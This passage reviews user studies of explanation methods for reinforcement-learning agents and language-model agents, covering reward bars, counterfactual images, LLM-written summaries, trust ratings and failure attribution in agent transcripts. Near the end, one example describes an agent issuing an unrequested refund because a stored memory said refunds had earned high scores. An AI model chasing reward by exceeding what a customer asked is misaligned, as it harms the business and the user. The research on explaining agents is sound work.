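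Participants saw either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly chosen ones, with or without bars. The groups without bars watched short videos, while those with bars saw still images of the same moments, because the bars change at every step and take time to read. For each pair of reward types, participants then judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. The analysis covered 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man.

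Bars improved people's answers in both games, whether the moments shown were important or random (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway, p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, important moments were better than random ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway, where Septon and colleagues suspect there were too few different ways to behave. With bars, the choice of moments made no significant overall difference in either game.

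Septon and colleagues think combining bars with important moments may help when an agent's preferences are close together. For "Fast and Furious", people who saw this combination were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random moments, 26% for important moments alone and 18% for random moments alone. But the uncertainty ranges for the two groups that saw bars overlap widely (41% to 69% with important moments and 34% to 54% with random ones). For the Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts, adding bars to the important moments made almost no difference (31% against 30%).

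Reward bars were clearly more useful here than saliency maps had been in 2021, but Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well. Participants had to identify which type of reward the agent prioritised, and the bars showed how much of each type it expected, so picking the tallest bar would often have given the correct answer. In Pac-Man, the researchers had even determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also show.

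That is still useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a car puts speed before safety. It is weaker evidence that the buyer could predict what the car will do at a busy junction. Anderson and colleagues' participants had to make predictions, and the bars helped them much less.

People who saw the bars answered correctly more often than those who watched videos of important moments, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

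### Changing the situation until the agent acts differently

A counterfactual explanation shows how a situation would have to differ for the agent to choose another action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a person whose loan application an AI system has rejected. The most helpful explanation may be the smallest change to the application that would get it accepted.

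*GANterfactual-RL*, a 2023 paper by Huber et al., gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that does not take the shortest route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost near that route, or it may have failed to identify the route as the shortest. If it would take the route in an otherwise identical picture without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason. A saliency map might have marked the ghost without showing how it affected the decision.

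The hard part is making such pictures. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat it as a translation problem:

1. The trained agent plays the game, and the program sorts the frames by the action the agent chose. It removes duplicates and keeps the same number of frames for each action.
2. A neural network learns to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, much as similar networks turn photographs of horses into zebras.
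3. Training rewards the network for three things: the new frame should look like a real one, it should seem to belong to the group for the desired action, and translating it back should recover the original. The last requirement discourages unnecessary changes.

The researchers then tested whether the agents took the desired action when given the new frames. The three Pac-Man agents did so for 46% to 59% of the frames, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). The new method is clearly better, but about half of its frames are still false explanations, since the agent would not have acted as they suggest.

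One likely reason is that the network trains against a second network, which has learned to guess the agent's action from a frame, rather than against the agent itself. The agents also normally receive four successive frames, but the method produces only one, so the researchers gave the agents four copies of it. This made every ghost in the test appear to stand still.

### Better understanding without better choices

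The user study again used three Pac-Man agents: one trained on the usual rewards, one rewarded only for power pills and one rewarded for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five still images chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Two of the three groups could also move a slider to turn each image into a counterfactual, made by the older method for one group and the newer method for the other. Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent. They earned a point for each agent they got right, so the maximum was three.

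People without counterfactuals scored 0.8 on average, people with the older kind scored 1.18, and people with the newer kind scored 1.65. People with the newer kind scored significantly higher than people with none (p = 0.001) and people with the older kind (p = 0.038).

How the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, anyone who had never looked at the counterfactuals. This left all 30 people in the control group but only 23 in the group with the newer counterfactuals. Careless participants were easier to detect in the groups that had a slider, because the researchers could see who hadn't used it, so the remaining 23 may have been more diligent on average than the control group.

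Participants also judged which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual significantly improved these judgments. As with saliency maps, knowing what an agent is trying to do does not tell people whether its strategy works well.

Counterfactuals also did not make people more satisfied. In the first task, the control group's satisfaction averaged 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.20 for people who saw the older counterfactuals (p = 0.004). For the newer ones, Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement over the control group (p = 0.996). A test for a decrease would have been significant. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated images.

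### Can the studies be compared?

The 2023 paper compares its results with those of two earlier studies. People with saliency maps achieved 37% of the maximum score in the 2021 study, people with counterfactuals about 50%, and people with Septon and colleagues' reward bars about 60%. (By the paper's own averages, the figure for counterfactuals is 55%.)

These percentages can't be used as a ranking because the tasks and scoring differed. In the 2021 study, participants could pick three objects and lost points for wrong ones, while in the 2023 study they lost the whole point if they picked even one wrong object. Septon and colleagues' participants chose among three answers to each question, so they would have scored about 33% by guessing.

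A safer comparison is how much each explanation added within its own study. In the 2021 study, adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips hardly changed the average object score. In the 2023 study, adding the newer counterfactuals to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV images roughly doubled it. Participants in both studies had to identify which objects mattered to Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so these results are some evidence that counterfactuals help more. But the switch from video to still images may account for part of the difference.

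Few studies avoid this problem by testing several kinds of explanation on one task, as Towers and colleagues did with goal naming. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) also compares explanations, testing reward bars against its own method, COViz, which changes the agent's action instead of the situation and shows what would have happened next. People identified agents' preferences significantly better with both together than with either alone. For randomly chosen moments, neither alone was reliably better than guessing. COViz probably did poorly there because a single unusual action often makes little difference when the agent can undo it.

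### Finding out why an agent failed

People often want an explanation because the agent has just done something wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) designed counterfactuals for this situation. Their agent learns a world model, which predicts how the world will change after each action. They added a reverse world model, which takes an outcome and an action and predicts what the world looked like before the action.

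Suppose a robot walks past the stove when its owner wanted it to cook. The ordinary world model predicts the result of cooking. The reverse model works back from that result to a picture of a kitchen in which the robot would have cooked, perhaps with the stove one square further left. The owner can compare this picture with the real kitchen and see that someone has moved the stove.

Seventy people watched a simulated agent fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in four scenarios. The researchers invented strange recipes, some of which included lava, so that people couldn't rely on common sense. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 people also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had expected. To identify what had gone wrong, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random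 guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unimportant object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and people with the pictures took no longer to answer. This is one of the largest benefits found in these studies. The task also has a practical use, since someone who knows that the stove has moved can move it back. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could use the pictures to correct an agent's behaviour.

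However, the experiment made the task easier than usual. The researchers trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen so that it would fail when anything moved. The generated pictures therefore tended to show the original kitchen, and participants could find the fault by spotting how it differed from the current one. With an agent trained in thousands of kitchens, there would be no single original layout to compare against. The researchers also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment the agent first went wrong, which a user would normally have to find.

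Unlike the Pac-Man counterfactuals, these pictures also improved people's opinions. Participants who saw them were more satisfied with the explanations (p = 0.004) and reported less mental effort (p = 0.0001) and more trust (p = 0.034). Singh and colleagues count the added trust as a success, but these participants had just watched the agent go wrong in all four scenarios, so greater trust in it would be hard to justify. Greater trust in the error reports would be more reasonable, and the ratings may partly reflect that, since one of the statements participants rated was "I am wary of the tool".

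### Summaries in words

Reward bars and counterfactuals, like saliency maps, explain one decision at a time and leave the viewer to work out the overall strategy. SySLLM uses a language model to describe that strategy for the viewer. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail and reports a test of it on about 200 people.

A rule-based program writes the log of the agent's play, which records what the agent can see, what it does and how much reward it has collected so far. The language model receives this log, a description of the game and instructions to look for recurring patterns, and writes ten summaries. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program averages the ten lists. It keeps the summary fifth-closest to the average, because the closest tend to be vague and the furthest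 tend to dwell on details.

In the user study, people watched two minutes of an agent's play, then read a written summary of the agent and watched a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video with 20 clips, in either order. 75.5% said the text was better than the video for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. One participant liked that the text explained why the agent seemed to turn at random corners.

Participants then received only one kind of summary and had to match each summary to one of three videos of different agents. There was no significant difference between text and clips for any agent, but the videos lasted only about 20 seconds each, so the task tested fairly basic understanding.

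Fluent text can mislead readers if the language model describes a strategy that the agent doesn't have. SySLLM reduces this risk by giving the model a log of what the agent did. It also generates ten summaries and chooses one near the average, which is less likely to include a claim found in only one of them. But if the model makes the same mistake in most of its summaries, the average will contain it too. The method doesn't check the finished text against the log.

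Admoni and colleagues instead asked experts to check the summaries afterwards. The experts watched about two minutes of each agent's play, wrote their own summaries and judged the points that appeared only in SySLLM's summaries. They accepted about 84% of these points, with partial agreement counted as half. They all rejected one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

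Agents that act at random provide a better test, because they have no strategy to find. The summary for a random agent in a small grid puzzle correctly described unstructured behaviour. The summary for another random agent, in a simplified version of Minecraft called Crafter, mentioned a "poor survival strategy", a failure to learn from mistakes and "predictable" behaviour. This agent had no survival strategy and was not trying to learn, but the experts accepted over 90% of the points in its summary, a higher share than for any other agent.

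Their approval therefore shows that a summary fits what an observer would see, but not that it correctly explains the behaviour. Some claims are easy to check, such as the claim that an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps, where the measured average was 20.25. The claim that an agent's turns came from a rule of following the wall on its right is harder to check. Someone would have to change the walls and see whether the agent still follows them, much as Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout.

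## Do people know whether they have understood the agent?

An explanation can seem right to people when it isn't, as the experts' approval of SySLLM's summary of a random agent showed. Many studies still judge explanations by asking viewers how well they understood the agent, how confident they feel or how much they trust it.

These are subjective measures, and Gyevnar and Towers argue that they reveal people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. The answers may also depend on who the participants are and how researchers word the questions. An objective measure records what people do after seeing the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", the ability of an explanation to change people's behaviour.

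They would still ask for opinions, partly because people are unlikely to adopt a tool they dislike. Comparing opinions with performance can also reveal people who are confident but wrong, and who may be worse off than if they had seen no explanation.

### What each objective measure can reveal

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their measures with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier. Skeletons threaten a villager, and the soldier can move or attack.

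| Measure | What the person has to work out or do | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether the soldier will go north or attack | Often easy to guess, and reveals little about a long plan |
| Sub-goal | Whether the soldier is making for the nearest bridge or the skeletons' cave | No agreed way to establish the right answer |
| Overall goal | Whether the soldier is protecting the villager or only killing skeletons | Requires a separately trained agent for each goal |
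| Counterfactual | Which change to the map would make the soldier act differently | The smallest such change takes a lot of computation to find |
| Team score | Complete a task together with the agent | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Conflict | Avoid getting in the agent's way | Difficult to measure |
| Time taken | Answer or finish quickly | Very noisy, and speed need not mean understanding |

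The choice of measure also limits which explanations researchers can test. A sentence that states the agent's next move would give away the answer to a question about that move, and a counterfactual explanation would do the same for a counterfactual question.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation, since people may favour certain answers or predict an agent well without help. They suggest this group could instead see a plain statement of the agent's next action, which describes the behaviour without explaining it.

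### Naming a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

In their 2025 study of goal naming, Towers and colleagues used four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first got 1 point for each dot it ate, and the second got 1 point for each energy pill or blue ghost. The third gained half a point for every step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every step, so it did best by dying quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 English speakers in North America and the UK. Each person saw four kinds of explanation in random order and answered four questions about each kind, which gave 400 answers per kind. A question showed a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour there, and the person chose among the four goals. The explanations were:

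- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
- a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map made with SARFA, which marks what mattered to the choice of that action.

People named the right goal 53.0% of the time with the video, 34.9% with the predicted rewards, 28.7% with the next action and 22.5% with the saliency map. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

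With the video, 44 of the 100 people got at least three of their four questions right. With the map, five did, the number expected if everyone had guessed.

The averages combine very different results for different goals. People who watched the video were best at identifying the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst at identifying the one that ate dots (40.5%). They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two can look alike over a few seconds because Ms. Pac-Man also eats dots on her way to pills and ghosts.

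The predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent that predicted negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. In principle, the chart held enough information to tell these apart too, since an agent rewarded for survival should predict the same half point at every step, while dots and ghosts bring rewards at irregular intervals. But using the chart this way requires knowing how each agent earned its rewards, and people said they understood the chart least of all the explanations.

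People who saw the next-action sentence were right about the survival agent 46.5% of the time and averaged about 23% for the other three goals. Much of their success with the survival agent was probably luck. They chose survival for 36% of all their answers, whichever agent they were judging, which raised their score when survival was correct.

### Did people misread the maps?

With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every agent. People most often mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent, and the death-seeking agent for the dot-eating agent. They most often mistook the pill-and-ghost agent and the survival agent for each other.

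Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misinterpreted the saliency maps. They suggest that a map can reveal a goal only if the network relies on the same parts of the screen that the viewer considers important for that goal. Someone who sees a highlighted ghost may think the agent is hunting it, but the ghost would matter just as much if the agent were fleeing from it.

This is plausible, and it fits Huber and colleagues' pilot tests, in which some viewers thought that attending to more of the screen was a sign of skill. But the pattern of answers is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone had guessed at random, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that the correct goal was not the most common answer for any of the four agents. The clearest case was the agent whose goal was to die, which 37 of 100 answers misidentified as the dot-eater. That is more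 than guessing would usually produce, though it is also the most extreme of several results. The study shows that these maps did not help people name the agents' goals, but it is less certain that the maps misled them.

### Why the video had an advantage

The gap of 30 percentage points between the video and the maps doesn't measure the value of saliency, because the map was a still image that explained one action, while the video showed several steps of behaviour. An agent's goal shows in what it does over time, so people could often see it directly in the video. No group saw the same video with and without maps, or the same position as both a map and a plain still image.

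Huber and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2021 by adding saliency maps to otherwise unchanged clips, and they too found little benefit. However, they used a different method to generate the maps and showed them on video. The two studies have opposite weaknesses, so their agreement is somewhat more persuasive than either result alone.

The video's success also provides little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS. Towers and colleagues chose each video because its starting point resembled the position in the question, not because the choice of action mattered there. Their result supports showing people behaviour, but it doesn't establish which behaviour to show. Even with the video, people were wrong nearly half the time about agents with only four possible goals.

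The researchers also acknowledge that several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and that four questions per explanation is very few for judging any one person. They add that the agents made some poor moves, which may have made their goals harder to recognise.

### Confidence and claimed understanding

After each answer, people rated their confidence from "very unconfident" to "very confident". After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated how easy it was to identify the goals and how well the explanation helped them understand. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the person chose one of the top two levels.

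| Explanation | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Claimed understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt confident about nearly half of their answers from saliency maps, and those answers were no better than guesses. When they had seen only the next action, their "very confident" answers were right 20.8% of the time. Confidence was a useful guide only with the video, where accuracy mostly rose as confidence rose.

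The ratings would have misled a researcher who relied on them. People claimed to understand almost as much from a sentence about the next move as from the video, although they did far better with the video. They rated the predicted rewards lowest on all three scales, yet these produced the second-best results. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between most of these overall ratings and accuracy, and only a weak one between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right.

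People who spent longer on the survey scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.325. Age, education and prior knowledge of AI or the game did not reliably predict scores.

Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. Counterfactuals and reward bars, for example, improved people's answers but not their satisfaction. Ratings and performance do sometimes agree, as they did for the choice of clips in part of the 2021 study. But researchers have to measure performance to know that, and once they have, they no longer need ratings as a substitute.

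### Do explanations raise trust whatever they contain?

Overconfidence matters more when it affects how people use a system as well as how they answer a questionnaire. A broader criticism of explainable AI is that explanations make people rely on a system more, even when it is wrong. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further, rejecting the assumption that explanations can bring people's trust into line with a system's ability. They argue that people take the mere presence of an explanation as "a general signal of competence" without evaluating its content.

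That phrase comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people think before they accept advice. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), making people commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so ratings were again a misleading guide to performance. However, comparing ways of making people think does not test whether they ignore the content of explanations.

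In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks from three datasets with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Bansal and colleagues also point out a flaw in earlier studies, which found that explanations improved people's decisions only when the AI was better than both the people and the best human-AI team. In that situation, anything that persuades people to follow the AI more often will improve their results, even an explanation with no useful content. Puri and colleagues' chess study has a similar problem. Stockfish is far stronger than a club player, so trusting the SARFA maps blindly would have done a player little harm.

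Even so, people can accept advice whether or not it is correct and still care what the explanation says. Bansal and colleagues' participants may have read the explanations carefully and found the wrong ones convincing. To test whether content affects trust, researchers have to change the content. Afroogh and colleagues cite a 2019 study of "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, and report that people trusted them about as much as real ones. This supports the claim that people trust explanations regardless of content, but not that they act on them regardless of content.

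Some of the other evidence is less conclusive. In a study of 457 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI gave advice with explanations. The explanations evidently didn't prevent this fall, but we can't tell whether they contributed to it without comparing it with the fall when the same AI gave no explanations.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite cases in which explanations lowered trust, for example by alerting people to a system's limitations. They acknowledge that this may be a success if people learn when not to trust the system. These cases also show that the content of an explanation sometimes affects trust.

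In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, people who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less than people who saw only good moves. A mistake in a clip is easy to recognise, but a saliency map or causal graph may look as convincing for a bad agent as for a good one. The argument about over-reliance is therefore probably stronger for maps and graphs than for clips, although none of these studies compared them directly. Most of the evidence also comes from systems that give advice one case at a time, which is different from watching an agent act.

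### How two studies from 2026 measured trust

Researchers who propose new methods still tend to measure trust with ratings. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains agents that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players build units and destroy the opponent's. It estimates from recordings how the number of one type of unit affects the number of another, and draws the result as a graph. A graph might show that more barracks lead to more long-range fighters, which lead to fewer heavy enemy units.

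Eight experienced strategy game players tried the method and rated their agreement with three statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act in line with the explanations, 4.00 for being able to anticipate the agents' next moves, and 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with the agents' strategies. None of the statements was about whether the agent plays well or when it is likely to fail.

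Zhang and colleagues included an objective test. Participants predicted what would happen a few steps later, and got all eight answers right with the causal graphs and four out of eight without them. Without the graphs, they could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each feature mattered. The result is encouraging, but eight answers per condition are too few to rule out chance, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. One question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, which is the kind of link the graphs display.

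*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used a larger sample of 50 people. Its method trains a decision tree to imitate an agent, so that people can follow a series of yes-or-no tests to an action. Participants worked out which action the tree would choose in each of four Ms. Pac-Man states, then rated their trust in the tree once, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The accuracy scores are objective, but they only measure whether people can follow a decision tree. Each step in the tree checks a numbered feature that a neural network extracts from the screen, for example whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no clear meaning, so someone could answer all four questions correctly without knowing what the ghosts in the game are.

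The trust rating is even harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues describe a task in which people compare clips of the original agent with clips of its imitation and rate their trust in each, but they report only the rating of the tree. Without a second rating to compare it to, a high rating might mean that the tree deserved trust or that people tend to trust trees. Zhang and colleagues' trust ratings have the same weakness, because people rated only one kind of explanation and never had to tell a good agent from a bad one.

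### Comparing trust with actual performance

Ventura and colleagues came closer to measuring appropriate trust, though with an image classifier instead of an agent. They showed 418 people in the UK a system that judges whether a mole is cancerous. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a saliency map. The classifier's accuracy differed across five sets of cases, so the researchers could compare people's trust with how accurate the system had been on the cases they saw.

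After each case, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on scales from 0 to 100. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Trust averaged 70 and estimated accuracy averaged 72. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that trust came closer to actual performance with experience, but the statistical model meant to test this directly did not give reliable estimates.

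They also varied what people learned about the system beforehand. Examples of good or bad predictions made little difference. The only introduction that had some effect was a warning that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the prediction, and it did not affect every measure.

The set of cases a person saw explained only 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings. It explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, and Ventura and colleagues infer from this that people noticed how good the predictions were. The 6.4% is a better indication of how much people noticed, because the system's performance varied between sets, so the distance would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating every time.

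All participants saw saliency maps, so the study can't show whether the maps helped. Participants with the most accurate estimates earned a bonus, but nobody had to decide whether to act on a prediction.

### What a test of appropriate trust would need

Such a test needs at least two agents of measured reliability, different enough that the right decision depends on the agent. People must also stand to lose something if they choose wrongly.

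Suppose a person can do a task correctly 75% of the time. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time and agent B 60%, so the person should rely on A and do the work instead of B. This invented example shows what three kinds of explanation might do:

| | Relies on A | Relies on B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Explanation that raises trust in both | 70% | 70% | 75% |
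| Explanation that separates them | 80% | 20% | 79.5% |

A study that measured only how much people trusted the agents would favour the useless explanation, because it raises trust in both. The study would probably miss the benefit of the useful explanation, which leaves average reliance unchanged. If the study included only agent A, both explanations would appear to help.

Solomon and colleagues' experiment on updated agents came closest to this design, since participants' bonuses depended partly on whether they relied on the agent in the final round. But each person made that choice only once, for the whole round. A driver has to decide from moment to moment, so a fuller test would measure how often each agent fails in particular situations and let people choose in which ones to take over. Huang and colleagues asked people about taking control in particular situations, but their answers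 had no consequences.

The test should also include one group that gets no explanation and another that gets a placebo, such as saliency maps from a different agent. If people rely on the agents in the same way with real and placebo maps, the content of the maps is not influencing their decisions.

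## Do these methods work beyond simple video games?

Most of the agents in these studies choose from a few possible moves in a small world that viewers can see all at once. Clips and saliency maps rely on this simplicity in several ways.

| Method | Needed from the agent | Needed for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of important moments | Q-values or action probabilities, and a simulator or recorded runs | Behaviour that people can follow by watching |
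| Blur and object maps | The ability to run the network on altered inputs | An input that people can read as a picture |
| Gradient maps and relevance propagation | Access to the network's weights | An input that people can read as a picture |

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the states an agent encounters and the actions it takes. Like ReShap, the method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, but it then uses a language model to put the tests in the tree that led to an action into words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's future actions more accurately.

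However, the agents in the accuracy tests followed hand-written rules in small grid worlds and Pac-Man. The method also needs states that consist of named facts, such as whether a room is unexplored. Training the tree requires access to the agent as well as recordings, because the procedure uses the agent's choice of action in situations that the tree reaches.

### Robots and continuous control

Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man agents had nine actions, but a robot whose motor can apply any force within a range has infinitely many. HIGHLIGHTS requires the Q-values of the best and worst actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2015) points out that finding even the best action means searching a continuous space for a function's maximum. The worst action is no easier to find, and its Q-value may be arbitrary, as with the neglected joystick moves in Pac-Man.

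The gap in value between the best and second-best actions is useless when actions are continuous. For any best action, another differs from it by a tiny amount of force and is worth almost exactly as much, so the gap is zero in every state. Huang and colleagues' score, the highest Q-value minus the mean, is easier to adapt because a program can estimate the mean by sampling actions at random.

With a simulator, researchers can also measure directly how much an action matters. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) describes a method that learns a few revealing states to evaluate policies, not to explain them to people. In one of these states, a simulated hopping robot failed immediately if it did nothing, but a single step of a good policy kept it going for longer. So robots also have moments that would make informative clips, and people can watch a hopping robot about as easily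 as Pac-Man.

Saliency maps are harder to adapt. If a robot senses only joint angles and speeds, there is no picture to lay the map over. A program can still score the importance of each number, but most viewers would learn little from knowing that the speed of the knee joint mattered.

### Why separate summaries misstate what a team does

The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes three rescue robots using six yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether it has detected the victim. That allows 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. The trained team reached only 63 of them, but with 577 transitions between them, far too many for a person to read. The paper therefore finds the most probable route from start to finish and charts which robots completed each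 task, and in what order.

That method assumes a single policy that controls the whole team. In a decentralised team, each agent follows its own policy and sees only what is near it. The obvious approach is to summarise each agent separately and show the summaries side by side, but this can describe something the team never does. Suppose two robots follow one of three plans:

| How often | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
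|---|---|---|
| 40% of runs | Rescues the victim | Fights the fire |
| 30% of runs | Fights the fire | Rescues the victim |
| 30% of runs | Fights the fire | Clears rubble |

Fighting the fire is the most common task for both Robot 1 (60% of runs) and Robot 2 (40%), so each robot's summary would show it. A reader comparing the summaries could conclude that both robots fight the fire and nobody rescues the victim, but no run turns out that way.

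Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead combine the agents' records of a run into one diagram:

1. The algorithm lists the tasks that each agent completed, in order.
2. It draws one box per task and writes in it the name of every agent that took part, so a box with two names shows cooperation.
3. It draws an arrow from each agent's task to that agent's next task.
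4. It removes any arrow that the others make unnecessary. If A leads to B and B leads to C, there is no need for an arrow from A to C.

If one robot does A and then C, while another does B and then helps with C, arrows lead from A and B to C. No arrow connects A and B, because the records don't show which came first.

Twenty people tested the method, each using both the new summaries and separate summaries shown side by side. They answered six questions with each type, such as which robots were most likely to do a task or whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate ones (p ≤ 0.01).

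Participants' opinions differed much less. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries (p ≤ 0.04), and one such result in seven comparisons could be due to chance. The ratings were similar even though participants gave them after learning how many questions they had got right. Boggess and colleagues suggest this was because people were more used to the flowchart style of the separate summaries.

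The researchers converted the diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of rules about order, and showed participants those instead. The table and list come close to stating the answers to some of the questions. The separate summaries were flowcharts, so the layout may account for part of the difference.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for large teams. The participants saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. But in the largest rescue scenario, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan was more frequent than any other.

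In a separate experiment, 21 people read answers to questions such as when two robots would do a certain task. The new answers distinguished between what must happen first and what may need to happen first, while the comparison answers gave only definite conditions. People predicted the team's behaviour significantly better with the new answers and rated them higher on all seven scales.

### Agents that act through text and software

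An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, including search queries, code and commands to other software. It usually has no Q-values, and nobody could list every text it might write and pick out the worst. Many companies also offer their models only as an online service, so users cannot access the weights.

People can't easily watch such an agent either. The research agents in the study of *Atlas* (2026), a tool for making sense of long runs, worked for 84 minutes on average and left about 170 items, many of them papers they had retrieved. Most of a transcript may also be irrelevant. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 runs of web-browsing agents and judged that only a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, dead ends and failed attempts.

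Selected steps from the transcript therefore replace the set of clips, and highlighted text replaces the saliency map.

### Picking out the steps that matter

HANSEL selects the web pages that an agent's answer depended on:

1. The program converts the log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its written reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
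3. A language model (GPT-5.4) reads the user's request, the agent's answer and the list of visits. It picks the pages that led to the answer and the relevant passages on each, leaving out abandoned plans and blocked pages.
4. The program reopens those pages, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the passages in red.

This reduced 497 page visits to 227. By the researchers' own labels, 80.2% of the selected pages were relevant, and the selection included 86.3% of all relevant pages. The language model sometimes presented a passage that was not on the page because it treated reasoning in the log as page content.

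Finding the step at which a run went wrong is much harder. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a test set of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, each labelled with its decisive error, the earliest critical mistake that caused the failure. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, report these results for finding the exact step:

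| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole transcript | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o goes through it step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 23.8% | 15.5% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. But even the best method in the table would point a reader to the wrong step most of the time.

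A failure can also result from several steps together, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes, and methods that change one step at a time cannot detect this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that has the agent redo a step and measures how the outcomes change, much as Grushin and colleagues did with game agents. The program can also estimate the combined effects of several steps. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes, and a real agent could be difficult to rerun if it has already sent an email or if a website it used has changed.

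### Tracing one action to a sentence

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a single action back to the text that prompted it. In one example, a customer asks for an update on a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores.

Their method first finds the important steps. It shows the model the transcript up to step i and calculates the log-probability ψᵢ that the model would now produce the action it eventually took. The score of a step is the increase when that step is added:

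gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

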